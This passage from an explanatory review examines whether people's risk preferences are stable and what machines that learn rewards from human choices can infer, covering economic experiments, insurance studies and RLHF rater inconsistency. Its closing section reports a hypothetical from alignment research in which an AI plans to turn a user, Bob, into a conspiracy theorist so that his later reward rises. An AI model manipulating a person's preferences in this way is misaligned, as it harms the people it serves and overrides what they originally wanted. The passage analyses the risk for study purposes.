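The evidence from this comparison is also much weaker for some rules than for others. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the rule about mixing both lotteries with a third. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, and to fit its opposite equally often. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data and found robust evidence of people treating violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, the one about removing an option and the one against cycles. There was little data to compare for some of the others. For example, participants broke the opposite of "make the same choice every time" only seven times. With 451 new participants, Bayle and colleagues then confirmed the result about removing an option, though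 the effects were smaller.

Benjamin and colleagues used a different check, asking students to reconsider some pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for conflicting pairs, so being asked to reconsider didn't by itself make them change their answers. But students eager to please would also have left matching answers alone, and the researchers acknowledge that their wording, "but in another question you chose", may have hinted at an error.

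In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the pressure to accept the rules. They left out the absurd rules, called the sensible ones "choice assistants", and let 237 students in Bonn review all their relevant choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In this example, a random number determines which column pays out.

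| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 0 euros | 30 euros | 9 euros | 0 euros |
| Lottery B | 9 euros | 9 euros | 0 euros | 30 euros |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of 30 euros, but A pays at least 9 euros 62% of the time and B only 58%, so choosing A follows the last of Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules. But if the last column comes up, a person who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid 30 euros. Someone who expects to regret this may deliberately choose B.

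Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning that the student rejected the rule and kept breaking it. The other 30% were mistakes, which the student corrected while endorsing the rule. This method may overcount intentional violations, because a student who declined a rule at the start and then changed nothing out of boredom would count as breaking it on purpose. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted the rule, so their method may undercount intentional violations. The measured share of mistakes therefore depends heavily on the design of the experiment.

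### Consistent today, different next month

Even sincere revisions could produce different preferences on different days. Someone in Savage's position might reverse the second choice in January and the first in February, and end up with a consistent pair of choices each time. If revision uncovers a lasting preference, people's final answers should match from one session to the next.

Benjamin and colleagues' students moved only slightly toward settling on one answer. Their first answers in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their final answers matched 72.2% of the time. Most of the students faced different amounts of money in the second session, which could justify some changes. Among those who faced the same amounts, the match rate was 72.5% for first answers and 77.7% for final answers. If each of these students had one fixed preference and every mismatch came from random slips,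 slips fell from about one answer in six to one in eight. Conflicts between forms fell much more, by nearly two thirds from the start of the first session to the end of the second.

The students' final answers matched more often than random choices would have, so they weren't just making them up. But they became consistent much faster within a session than between sessions. They also didn't revise towards their answers to any one form of the question, even the simplest. Benjamin and colleagues had hoped to find a form whose first answers would predict the revised ones, so that researchers could skip the revision, but none of the seven they tested did.

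## Do measured preferences predict decisions outside the experiment?

Measured risk preferences predict some decisions outside the experiment, but mostly weakly. The predictions get weaker as the decisions become less similar to the measurement. Employees who buy more cover than their colleagues on one kind of insurance tend to do so on another, but their insurance choices predict almost nothing about how they invest. In the largest study to compare self-ratings with lottery tasks, self-ratings predicted everyday behaviour much better, possibly because they reflect more than one attitude to risk.

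### The same household, at home and in the car

Most insurance policies have a deductible, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves. A lower deductible means a higher premium. Suppose a household has a 5% chance each year of claiming on its home policy and a 5% chance of claiming on its car policy. Cutting either deductible from $500 to $250 would save it $12.50 a year on average. If it pays an extra $20 a year for the cut on its home policy, it is risk averse. But if it also refuses to pay $15 a year for the same cut on its car policy, no single level of risk aversion fits both choices.

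Real policies differ in their odds and prices, so researchers need a model to compare people's choices between them. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, used households' deductible choices for car and home insurance. They assumed that households know their true chances of a claim and maximise expected utility, and that claims arrive at random at a steady average rate. They rejected the hypothesis that each household has the same level of risk aversion for both kinds of insurance. Many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars, and the researchers found the same pattern under several other modelling assumptions.

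The rejection applies to the whole set of assumptions, not only to stability. Suppose a household treats a 2% chance of a loss as if it were 5%, but judges a 10% chance correctly. It will seem more risk averse about the rarer loss, even if its attitude to risk never changes. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) instead assumed that preferences are stable across three kinds of insurance, allowed for departures from expected utility theory, and used the stability assumption to narrow down each household's parameters. Because this approach assumes stability, it provides no independent evidence that preferences are stable.

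### Six choices by 12,752 employees

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, studied employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa. In 2004, the company introduced new benefits, so most employees in the sample had to choose afresh how much cover to take for health, prescription drugs, dental care, and short- and long-term disability. Employees also decided how much of their retirement contributions to put into the two safest funds. Within each kind of insurance, the options differed only in how much financial risk they left with the employee, so Einav and colleagues could rank them from riskiest to safest.

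| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental care | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Retirement funds and any kind of insurance | 0.03 to 0.06 |

Someone with a chronic illness might buy generous health and drug cover regardless of her attitude to risk. Einav and colleagues therefore adjusted for each employee's predicted and actual claims, but this lowered the average correlation only from 0.26 to 0.23 in their main model.

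"How General Are Risk Preferences?" argues that the correlations between an employee's different insurance choices are stronger than they look. An employee's other choices explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in any one insurance choice, while demographic facts such as age, sex and wage explained at most 4.4%. Employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the menu changed, had a correlation of only about 0.20, which is about the same as the correlation between different kinds of insurance choices in the same year.

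The format may have contributed to this agreement. Employees made all five insurance choices on one worksheet during the same enrolment period, and 26% of those in a later part of the analysis took the safest option every time. Some of them may have habitually picked the most generous plan, which would be a method effect. The pattern nearly disappeared in the retirement decision, which had a different format. Insurance choices explained 0.4% of the variation in how employees invested, while demographics explained 4.3%. The link was somewhat stronger among better-paid employees, but their correlation between health cover and safe investment was still below 0.1.

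### Why the two insurance studies seem to disagree

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum tested whether a household is equally risk averse in every domain. Einav and colleagues mainly tested whether people who are more risk averse than others in one domain are also more risk averse than others in the rest. If every household were three times as risk averse about its home as about its car, the first test would reject stability, but the second would show perfect agreement because households would rank in the same order in both domains.

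Einav and colleagues also estimated how many employees could have made all six choices with a single level of risk aversion. In their model, an employee evaluates an insurance plan by the expected utility of

w − p − λc,

where w is her income or wealth, p is the premium and c is what she has to pay herself if something goes wrong. The factor λ is the same for all employees but can differ between kinds of choice. With a λ of 0.5, people treat a $1,000 bill as if it were $500, perhaps because they underestimate the risk. This allows everyone to be more cautious about dental bills than about disability, for example, without anyone changing rank.

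With the best-fitting values of λ, one level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for about 30% of employees. When Einav and colleagues set every λ to 1, so that the level itself had to match, the share fell to 8% or less. This stricter test is similar to the 2011 one, and its result agrees with the 2011 rejection. Letting λ vary only for the retirement decision brought the share back to 28%, so most of the mismatch in levels was between insurance and investment.

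The 30% should also be compared with a baseline, because about 5% of employees took the safest option in all six cases, and the model can always explain those choices. For the five insurance choices alone, the share rises to 38%, but this includes the 26% who always chose the safest plan.

Ranks can also change from one insurance choice to another. In *Different Contexts*, Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' ranks across three deductibles and two limits on liability cover. A deductible concerns a fairly small loss, while a liability limit matters only if the household owes someone a very large sum. Ranks were stable between choices with similar stakes, but not between choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. The Alcoa plans differed by fairly similar amounts of money, which may have helped keep employees'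 ranks stable.

### Lottery tasks and self-ratings

These insurance studies use one real decision to predict another, but most researchers want to know whether a short task or questionnaire can predict real decisions.

In *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2011), Thomas Dohmen and colleagues argued for the general self-rating by comparing answers from a large German survey with respondents' reports of their own behaviour. According to Einav and colleagues' summary, the study found that people's attitudes to risk had an important general component, which explained little of their risk taking in absolute terms but did well compared with other predictors.

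Lottery tasks have a weaker record. In *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior under Risk* (2019; journal version 2020), Charness, Garcia and colleagues found that measures of risk attitude predicted other financial decisions in the laboratory but not risk taking in everyday life. Simple measures predicted the laboratory decisions better than complex ones.

*The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) reports the study of 4,282 Dutch people mentioned earlier. It also summarises the work of Charness and colleagues and two similar studies, one by Matteo Galizzi and colleagues in Britain and one by Menkhoff and Sakha in Thailand. The table shows how many kinds of behaviour had a statistically significant relationship with each measure.

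| Participants | Kinds of behaviour tested | Each lottery task | Each self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 661 British adults | 8 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| 760 rural Thai households | 11 | At most 3 | At most 3 |
| 1,122 Dutch adults (Charness and colleagues) | 6 | None | None |
| 4,282 Dutch workers (Bokern and colleagues) | 7 | At most 3 | At least 6 |

Self-ratings did clearly better only in the largest sample, partly because larger samples can detect weaker correlations. With 661 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.08 to pass the usual test of significance, but with 4,282 it only has to reach about 0.03. Charness and colleagues gave different methods to different people. If they formed five groups of equal size, each had about 225 people, and a correlation had to reach about 0.13 to be significant. Their null results are therefore compatible with weak relationships of the kind many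 other studies report.

Sample size can't explain the gap between tasks and self-ratings in Bokern and colleagues' study, because the same people completed both. Random error in the tasks can't explain it either, because the gap remained after they corrected for that error. They also found little evidence that the tasks failed because they were too complicated.

Bokern and colleagues took most of their information on behaviour, including savings, investments, debt and self-employment, from official registers. This limits the influence of self-image, which could make people's self-ratings agree with their own reports of risky behaviour even if neither were accurate. After correction for error, people who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments. Overall, about 30% of people in the study owned investments.

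Register data don't show whether the preference or the behaviour came first, however. A woman who owns shares may rate herself as willing to take financial risks because she remembers buying them. Her answer would then summarise her past behaviour instead of revealing a preference that caused it. It could still help predict what she does next, but a better test would compare her answer with decisions she makes later.

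### The case against risk parameters

Economists represent risk aversion by the curvature of a utility function. In *Risky Curves* (2014), Daniel Friedman, Mark Isaac, Duncan James and Shyam Sunder ask whether, after almost seventy years of attempts to estimate these curves, "the failure to find stable results is the result".

According to Bokern and colleagues, the book's literature review finds that preference estimates are related weakly or not at all to everyday behaviour and to other decisions in the laboratory. They say it also finds that the estimates differ between tasks and change with wording, stakes and payment method.

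An economist can find a value of the risk-aversion coefficient r that fits almost any sensible choice from a menu of lotteries. That value is useful only if it also predicts the person's next choice, preferably in another setting. If the economist needs one r for the person's lottery choice, another for their car insurance and a third for their investments, the three values describe those choices without explaining them.

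The Alcoa study supports part of this criticism. A single level of risk aversion fitted very few employees across all six choices, and the model could fit many more only with an extra factor for investment. But that factor was the same for everyone, so it can't explain why the same employees tended to take more risk than their colleagues in several kinds of insurance. Some individual difference carried over between choices, even if an r estimated from one choice would have poorly predicted the level of risk aversion in another.

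Noise weakens correlations, and defenders of risk parameters often use it to explain why the parameters predict behaviour poorly. In the Dutch study, however, correcting for noise made little difference to how many kinds of behaviour the tasks predicted. Self-ratings did predict behaviour in that study, but this doesn't support the parameters, because self-ratings don't measure the curvature of a utility function. A stronger defence would have to show that curvature predicts behaviour when economists measure it properly.

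### Prudence and temperance

Schneider and Sutter reply that researchers have been looking at only one feature of the curve. People may also care about when they face a risk and what other risks they face at the same time.

One of their tasks illustrates prudence. A pupil chooses between two options, each with four equally likely payments in tokens.

| Option | Possible payments |
|---|---|
| A | 30, 70, 100 or 100 |
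| B | 50, 50, 80 or 120 |

Both options give the pupil an even chance of 50 or 100 tokens. Option A adds a coin flip to win or lose 20 tokens if she gets 50, and option B adds it if she gets 100. A prudent pupil chooses B because she would rather face the extra risk when she has more tokens. Both options have an average of 75 tokens and the same variance, so a dislike of variance can't explain her choice.

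For temperance, suppose she has 100 tokens and there are two separate risks, one of plus or minus 20 and one of plus or minus 30. She can choose a coin flip that decides which one of the risks she faces, or a coin flip that decides whether she faces both or neither. A temperate person prefers the first, which leaves her with between 70 and 130 tokens, while the second could leave her with as few as 50 or as many as 150. The average and the variance are again the same.

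Schneider and Sutter measured all three attitudes with 18 simple choices between a sure payment and a coin flip. Suppose a pupil values an even chance of 0 or 140 tokens at 50. If 0 tokens have a utility of 0 and 140 have a utility of 1, then 50 must have a utility of 0.5. If she values an even chance of 0 or 50 at 20, and one of 50 or 140 at 90, then 20 has a utility of 0.25 and 90 has a utility of 0.75. Schneider and Sutter fitted a smooth curve through such points and calculated

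- risk aversion as −u″/u′, which is positive if the curve gets flatter as payments rise
- prudence as u‴/u′, which is positive if the flattening slows down
- temperance as −u⁗/u′, which depends on how that slowing itself changes.

The usual CRRA formula can't separate risk aversion, prudence and temperance, because a person's r determines all three. At a payment of x, prudence equals r(r + 1)/x² and temperance equals r(r + 1)(r + 2)/x³. Anyone with an r between −1 and 0, who mildly likes risk, therefore has to be imprudent under the formula, though Schneider and Sutter's method lets such a person be prudent.

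### What the pupils did outside the experiment

The 658 pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18, also answered questions about health, money, planning and the environment, such as whether they felt nervous without their phones and how much of a 50-euro gift they would save. The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the change in a behaviour, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the attitude. The first three columns come from a joint analysis, and the self-rating comes from a separate one.

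| Behaviour | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance | Self-rated willingness to take risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone addiction | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Addictive behaviour overall | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Saving | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Risky investment | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Eco-friendly behaviour | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Cautious planning | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

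Schneider and Sutter found that prudent pupils reported less addictive behaviour, that prudence and temperance were related to saving, and that temperance was related to risky investment. They found no relationship between risk aversion and any of these outcomes, but risk aversion was related to others, such as eco-friendly behaviour and whether pupils wanted a job with competitive pay.

The health result is more convincing than the financial one. A simpler measure of risk aversion, analysed by itself, gives a range of about −0.11 to 0.03 for smartphone addiction, which excludes an effect as large as the one for prudence. The joint analysis estimates risk aversion too imprecisely to exclude an effect that large on addictive behaviour. For saving, the estimate for risk aversion is slightly larger than the one for temperance, and it fails the significance test only because its margin of error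 is three times as wide. The data therefore don't show that risk aversion is irrelevant to saving.

The theory behind prudence also had mixed success. It predicts that prudent people put less effort into preventing immediate problems, because they prefer to keep their resources for whatever may go wrong. Prudent pupils did report taking fewer precautions of this kind, such as packing food for a journey. The theory also predicts that prudent people do more to prevent distant problems and less for the environment, but Schneider and Sutter found neither pattern.

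All these effects are modest, and the behaviour is self-reported. The pupils were also young and had little experience of managing money. But in 2014, Charles Noussair and two colleagues had already linked prudence and temperance to the financial decisions of Dutch adults, so the financial pattern isn't unique to schoolchildren.

### Why a self-rating can predict more than a lottery

The pupils' self-ratings were related to 6 of the 11 kinds of behaviour in the study, compared with 4 for the simple measure of risk aversion, though some of these relationships were weak. The self-ratings were still related to prudence, and slightly to temperance, after Schneider and Sutter adjusted for the other two attitudes. When they accounted for prudence and temperance, the self-ratings no longer predicted health behaviour or whether pupils bought insurance.

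So a self-rating may predict more because it mixes several attitudes, at least one of which is likely to matter for a given decision. This can't be the whole explanation, since self-ratings still predicted short-term prevention after the adjustment. The mixture also makes a self-rating a poor measure of risk aversion alone. An economist who uses a rating of 7 out of 10 as the value of r in a model may attribute an effect of prudence to risk aversion.

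Describing a stable risk preference may therefore take several numbers. Two people could have the same r but differ in how much they save when their income becomes uncertain. A researcher who measured only r might wrongly conclude that preferences don't affect behaviour, or that one person's preferences had changed.

It's less clear how many parameters are necessary. Among the pupils, risk aversion and temperance had a correlation of 0.87, so measuring temperance separately may add little. The correlation between risk aversion and prudence was 0.56, so prudence is more plausibly a distinct attitude. Extra parameters also make it easier to fit choices that people have already made, a practice that *Risky Curves* criticises. And Schneider and Sutter measured each pupil only once, so we can't tell from their data whether a prudent twelve-year-old will still be prudent at thirty, or will smoke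 less and save more than her classmates.

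## What can a machine that infers a reward learn from such answers?

A machine can learn to predict a person's answers to questions like the ones it has already seen. Whether it has also learned what the person wants depends on assumptions that it can't check by collecting more answers. The usual assumption is that each person has one fixed reward function and makes random mistakes. If the format of a question shifts answers in one direction, extra answers only make the machine more certain of a distorted estimate.

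### From choices to a reward

A reward function, the machine's version of a utility function, gives each outcome or action a number. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the machine must also act on the person's behalf while still learning the reward. In a related method, chatbot developers ask people which of two responses is better, fit a reward function to the answers, and train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

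All three methods need a rule that connects rewards to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, in which the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of c).

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best one.

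Suppose a machine has to pick a fund for a woman's savings. It starts with a 50% probability that she is cautious, meaning the safe fund is worth one unit more to her than the risky one, and a 50% probability that she is bold, meaning the safe fund is worth one unit less. With a β of 1, a cautious person picks the safe fund 73% of the time and a bold person 27% of the time. If she picks the safe fund, the probability that she is cautious rises to 73%. A second safe choice raises it to 88%, and five in a row raise it to over 99%.

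Spicer and colleagues found that people choosing between gambles contradicted themselves more often when the two options were almost equally good, as the rule predicts. But the rule also implies that people are always more likely to choose the better option. If most people make the same mistake most of the time, the machine will count the mistake as something they want.

### Four accounts of the same answers

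The evidence is consistent with at least four explanations of a person's answers. The table shows what a machine would learn under each explanation from unlimited answers to one kind of question, such as the lowest price at which someone would sell a bet.

| What lies behind the answers | What the machine's estimate settles on |
|---|---|
| One stable reward plus random noise | The person's reward |
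| One stable reward plus a bias specific to the method | The reward plus the bias |
| Several stable traits, each governing some kinds of decision | The trait that governs this kind of question |
| No reward until someone asks | A summary of how the person constructs answers to this kind of question |

In all four cases, the machine would predict the person's next selling price about as well as anyone could, so accurate predictions don't show which account is right.

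Eliciting preferences by a second method can rule out the simplest account, in which a person has one reward and makes random mistakes. Some people, as noted earlier, choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. If a woman does this every time, a machine that fits the simplest account to equal numbers of her choices and prices will estimate that she is indifferent and answers at random, even though she is consistent within each method. Adding more pricing questions will shift the estimate towards the riskier bet, and adding more choices will shift it towards the safer one.

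Random noise alone can't explain the mismatch, but we can't tell from the mismatch whether her prices are biased, her choices are biased, the two reflect different traits, or she had no preference before the first question.

### How much one task can reveal

Frey and colleagues' Basel-Berlin data give a rough idea of how far a machine could get with risk preference. Their behavioural measures correlated at 0.08 with each other and at 0.46 with themselves six months later. If each score has a variance of 1, we can divide it into three parts:

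- 0.08 from a trait that all the tasks share
- 0.38 from something lasting that affects only one task
- 0.54 from everything that differs between sessions, including random error.

Unlimited data from one task average out the last part but leave the other two. The machine's estimate then correlates with the shared trait at

√(0.08 / 0.46) ≈ 0.42.

With unlimited data from each of k tasks, the task-specific parts also begin to cancel out, and the correlation becomes

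√(0.08 / (0.08 + 0.38/k)).

| Data | Correlation with the shared trait |
|---|---|
| One score on one task | 0.28 |
| Unlimited data from one task | 0.42 |
| One score on each of three tasks | 0.45 |
| One score on each of six tasks | 0.59 |
| Unlimited data from six tasks | 0.75 |
| Unlimited data from 20 tasks | 0.90 |

One session with three different tasks provides slightly more information about the trait they share than unlimited answers to one of them. Those unlimited answers would still leave 83% of the variation in the trait unexplained, but a machine that assumed one reward plus noise would calculate that no uncertainty remained.

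The calculation assumes that every pair of tasks correlates at 0.08, that each task reflects the shared trait equally, and that the task-specific parts are unrelated. It also assumes that the trait and the task-specific parts stay fixed, and that the data come from many different days, so that daily variation averages out. The retest correlation is an average from only 109 people. The shared trait may partly be carelessness or skill with numbers instead of a preference.

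The result also depends heavily on how varied the tasks are. The behavioural measures in the panels that Bagaïni and colleagues pooled were more alike. Given their figures of 0.20 for agreement and 0.25 for reliability, a score based on unlimited data from one task would correlate at about 0.89 with the trait the tasks share. One kind of question may therefore be enough if the machine only has to make similar decisions.

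### Telling a taste from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine could not work out both a person's reward and her biases from her behaviour alone, even if it observed everything she did in every possible situation.

They explain behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the actions. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. For example, here are four explanations of why a woman buys a lot of insurance.

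| Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|
| She dislikes risk | Mostly sensible, with some biases |
| She wants nothing | Produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants |
| She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment | Always picks the best action |
| She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment | Always picks the worst action |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't show which is right. Whatever the machine does for her, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its loss, compared with the best possible course of action, is at least half the largest possible loss.

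Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any program that explains the woman's behaviour contains enough information to generate it. Adding a few instructions, such as "treat whatever she does as what she wants", turns that program into one of the strange explanations, so the strange explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

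The sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones. It has to record, for instance, how much an arbitrary number shifts what this woman will pay for wine and, separately, for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. The rest of their argument holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

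People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what a reasonable person would want and what mistakes she would make. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building some into the machine. A researcher who treats a person's reconsidered choices as closer to her real preferences is already making a normative assumption.

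Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose another assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A machine using this assumption would treat shortcuts and forgetfulness as likely, but not someone always picking the worst action. It would also give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured the effect of unstable answers on a machine that learns from them. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including dependent children, years of life a transplant would add, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past violent crimes.

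Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 pairs each over as long as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the facts and the patients' positions each time so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions, and 132 of these completed all five.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues counted how often a person departed from her own most common answer. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. The 20% figure is more than half the rate expected from random answers. Someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from her most common answer only about 34% to 38% of the time, because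 with six to ten answers one patient usually comes out ahead by chance.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session, and checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They then split the participants at the median on both measures.

| Repeated answers | Models from different sessions | Participants |
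|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 |

Finally, they trained AI models to predict answers the models had not seen. With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. With a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for all four groups.

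Some of this gap was inevitable. If a person's answers are partly random, no model can predict them well, even one that represents her values exactly. Changes over time are more informative, because pure noise would be just as hard to predict next week as today. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, in three of four cases its errors for the most unstable group rose with the number of questions since training. This suggests that something about these people's decisions had changed, though growing fatigue would produce a similar pattern.

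Participants changed their answers more often when the choice was difficult, when they used more of the eight facts, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes weren't just random noise. The result for difficulty is weak evidence, because the exponential choice rule also predicts more random reversals between options of similar value. If slower answers are less stable, a machine that gives them more weight may be relying on the decisions people found hardest.

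The people with stable answers came to rely more on the fact they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case a machine should learn from their early answers, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should learn from the late ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons. The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few days, so doctors' judgments, or changes over years, could differ.

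### People who rate chatbots

The people whose judgments train chatbots also contradict themselves, though few studies have retested them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, had people compare two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again.

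| First judgment | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If these people had fixed preferences and made random errors, they erred about one time in five, compared with one in nine for the gambles in Spicer and colleagues' first experiment. With only ten people, both the overall figure and the gap between slight and strong preferences are uncertain.

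The study then trained a reward model on the strong preferences, and the model predicted 72.8% of them correctly. A model that always predicted these people's fixed preferences would have been right about 85% of the time. That is higher than the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with their own strong preferences on a retest, because a slip on either date can make the two answers differ, while a prediction is checked against only one answer.

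Carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation for such reversals. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two AI responses were, not which one they preferred. When the same pair reappeared after a long delay and in reverse order, people gave highly consistent answers. So raters can compare such texts reliably, and part of the difficulty may be deciding which one is better.

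Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and direct comparisons between pairs. The scores and the direct comparisons disagreed about which response was better in 58% of 500 comparisons by people, and in 59.4% of comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI model. These figures include cases where two responses had the same score but one won the direct comparison, so not every disagreement was a reversal. People tended to give higher scores to responses with more information, but cared more about accuracy when comparing two directly.

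Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on the AI's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged by direct comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. The benefit of training on comparisons largely disappeared when people gave scores instead, as we would expect if the reward model had partly learned the elicitation method.

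Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice, but on some trials the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised the rejected response in detail. This suggests that asking raters for reasons is a poor way to check their answers. The 91% doesn't measure how often preferences change, because nobody chose again, and the page didn't show the two responses side by side.

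Wu also showed that developers could easily miss unreliable answers. Reversing 10% of the labels in a training set lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing half made the model useless for picking good responses, although the scores it gave to its own picks kept rising. Reversals did far more damage in close comparisons, where people also contradict themselves most.

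### Simulations of particular people

A machine might do better with more than a list of choices. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 Americans a two-hour interview and several surveys. In the 2026 revision, they gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, told it to answer as each person would, and compared its answers with the person's own. The participants also answered everything again two weeks later.

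| | General Social Survey, answers matched | Five economic games, average error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interview and surveys helped the simulations a great deal with questions about politics, religion and family, but in games such as the dictator game and the public-goods game, the simulations did no better than a guess that ignores the individual. Their choices in the games also came closer to maximizing earnings than the real participants' choices did.

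In the games, even a person's own earlier choice predicted her later one only moderately well. But it did better than any of these simulations, so two hours of talk about her life hadn't captured everything about how she played. This fits the wider evidence that self-descriptions and choices in tasks have little in common. It also means that a machine can predict someone's stated attitudes well and still fail to predict how she will divide money with a stranger.

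### Putting the doubt into the model

The most direct response is to model how the question affects the answer. A developer could add a term for each method to the choice rule, so that the machine accounts for selling prices being too high for long shots. The data can show how far two methods differ but not which one is off, as with the two prices for the coffee mug, so the developer has to decide.

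Developers can also change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways to make people's judgments fit the rule the machine uses to infer a reward: showing people the quantities in the rule, training them to apply it, and rewording the question. Rewording had a clear effect only in some settings, and showing people the quantities requires the developer to know the reward already. Training corrects an error if people already have a preference but express it badly, but if they construct preferences as they answer, it helps create the preference that the machine then learns.

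Another response is to combine answers from several elicitation methods. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that comparisons, rewards and punishments, and switching a robot off can fit the same exponential rule. The machine treats each act as a choice from a set of possible acts, and assumes the same reward guides every choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this idea to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

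The calculation with six tasks shows why it helps to use varied elicitation methods. But a formula with one reward and random noise treats every systematic difference between methods as noise, so the inferred reward depends on how much of each kind of feedback the developer collects. The machine needs both feedback from varied methods and a formula with a separate term for each method's effect.

A machine can also keep some uncertainty and ask before it acts, which is the main attraction of an assistance game. This works only if the machine considers the right possibilities. If its model doesn't include method effects, its uncertainty will vanish after enough answers, as in the example with one task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that can represent a range of values for each option, or a person who thinks neither of two options is better but doesn't think they are equal. The machine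 could then report that the person has no settled preference instead of assigning her one.

### When the reward changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that the reward stays the same. In their model, the person's reward function is part of the world, and the machine's actions can change it.

In one of their examples, a machine can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the idea at first, so the first exposure counts as −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure counts as +100. A machine that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Under Bob's original preferences it should never do this, while under his later ones it always should, and the mathematics doesn't determine which preferences to follow.

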